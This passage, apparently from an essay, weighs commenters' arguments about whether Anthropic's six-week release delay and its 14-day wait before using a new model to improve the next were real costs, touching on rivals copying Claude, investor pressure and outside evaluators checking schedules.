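Some critics doubt that the six-week delay cost Anthropic anything. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. A third commenter, Jacob Young, replies that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That is plausible, but much less so if the original schedule was vague.

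UNN also sees investors' influence in Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60–90 days. Investors may well be part of the reason, but a company that honestly feared competition would also accept a longer wait by law than it would adopt alone, since a law would bind its domestic rivals too.

Much of this argument depends on how fast rivals would advance if the leader stopped. If they rely mainly on their own research, they will keep advancing at the same pace, but if they learn a lot by copying the leader's models, holding back a release slows them too. According to the roadmap, an early slowdown would be "basically free" if Chinese progress came mostly from leaked American models and methods. Some copying does happen, since other developers have paid to train their models on Claude's answers,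 but nobody has measured how much time it saves them.

People also disagree about what a company loses by coming second. According to Constantin, Amodei says his strategy of setting an example for the industry works only at the frontier. Thezvi replies that a company can set the same example from second place. Amodei's evidence partly supports this. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that other companies copied the practice after candidates told them it was the reason. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily need the best model for this to work, although researchers might be less keen to join a company that was falling behind.

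Other facts would be easier to establish, because Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pretraining, what its researchers did during the delay, and whether any of them resigned or any customers cut their spending. It has an interest in making the sacrifice look large to the public and small to its shareholders, so its own account isn't enough. The outside evaluators already working there could check the original schedule and publish how long the delay was.
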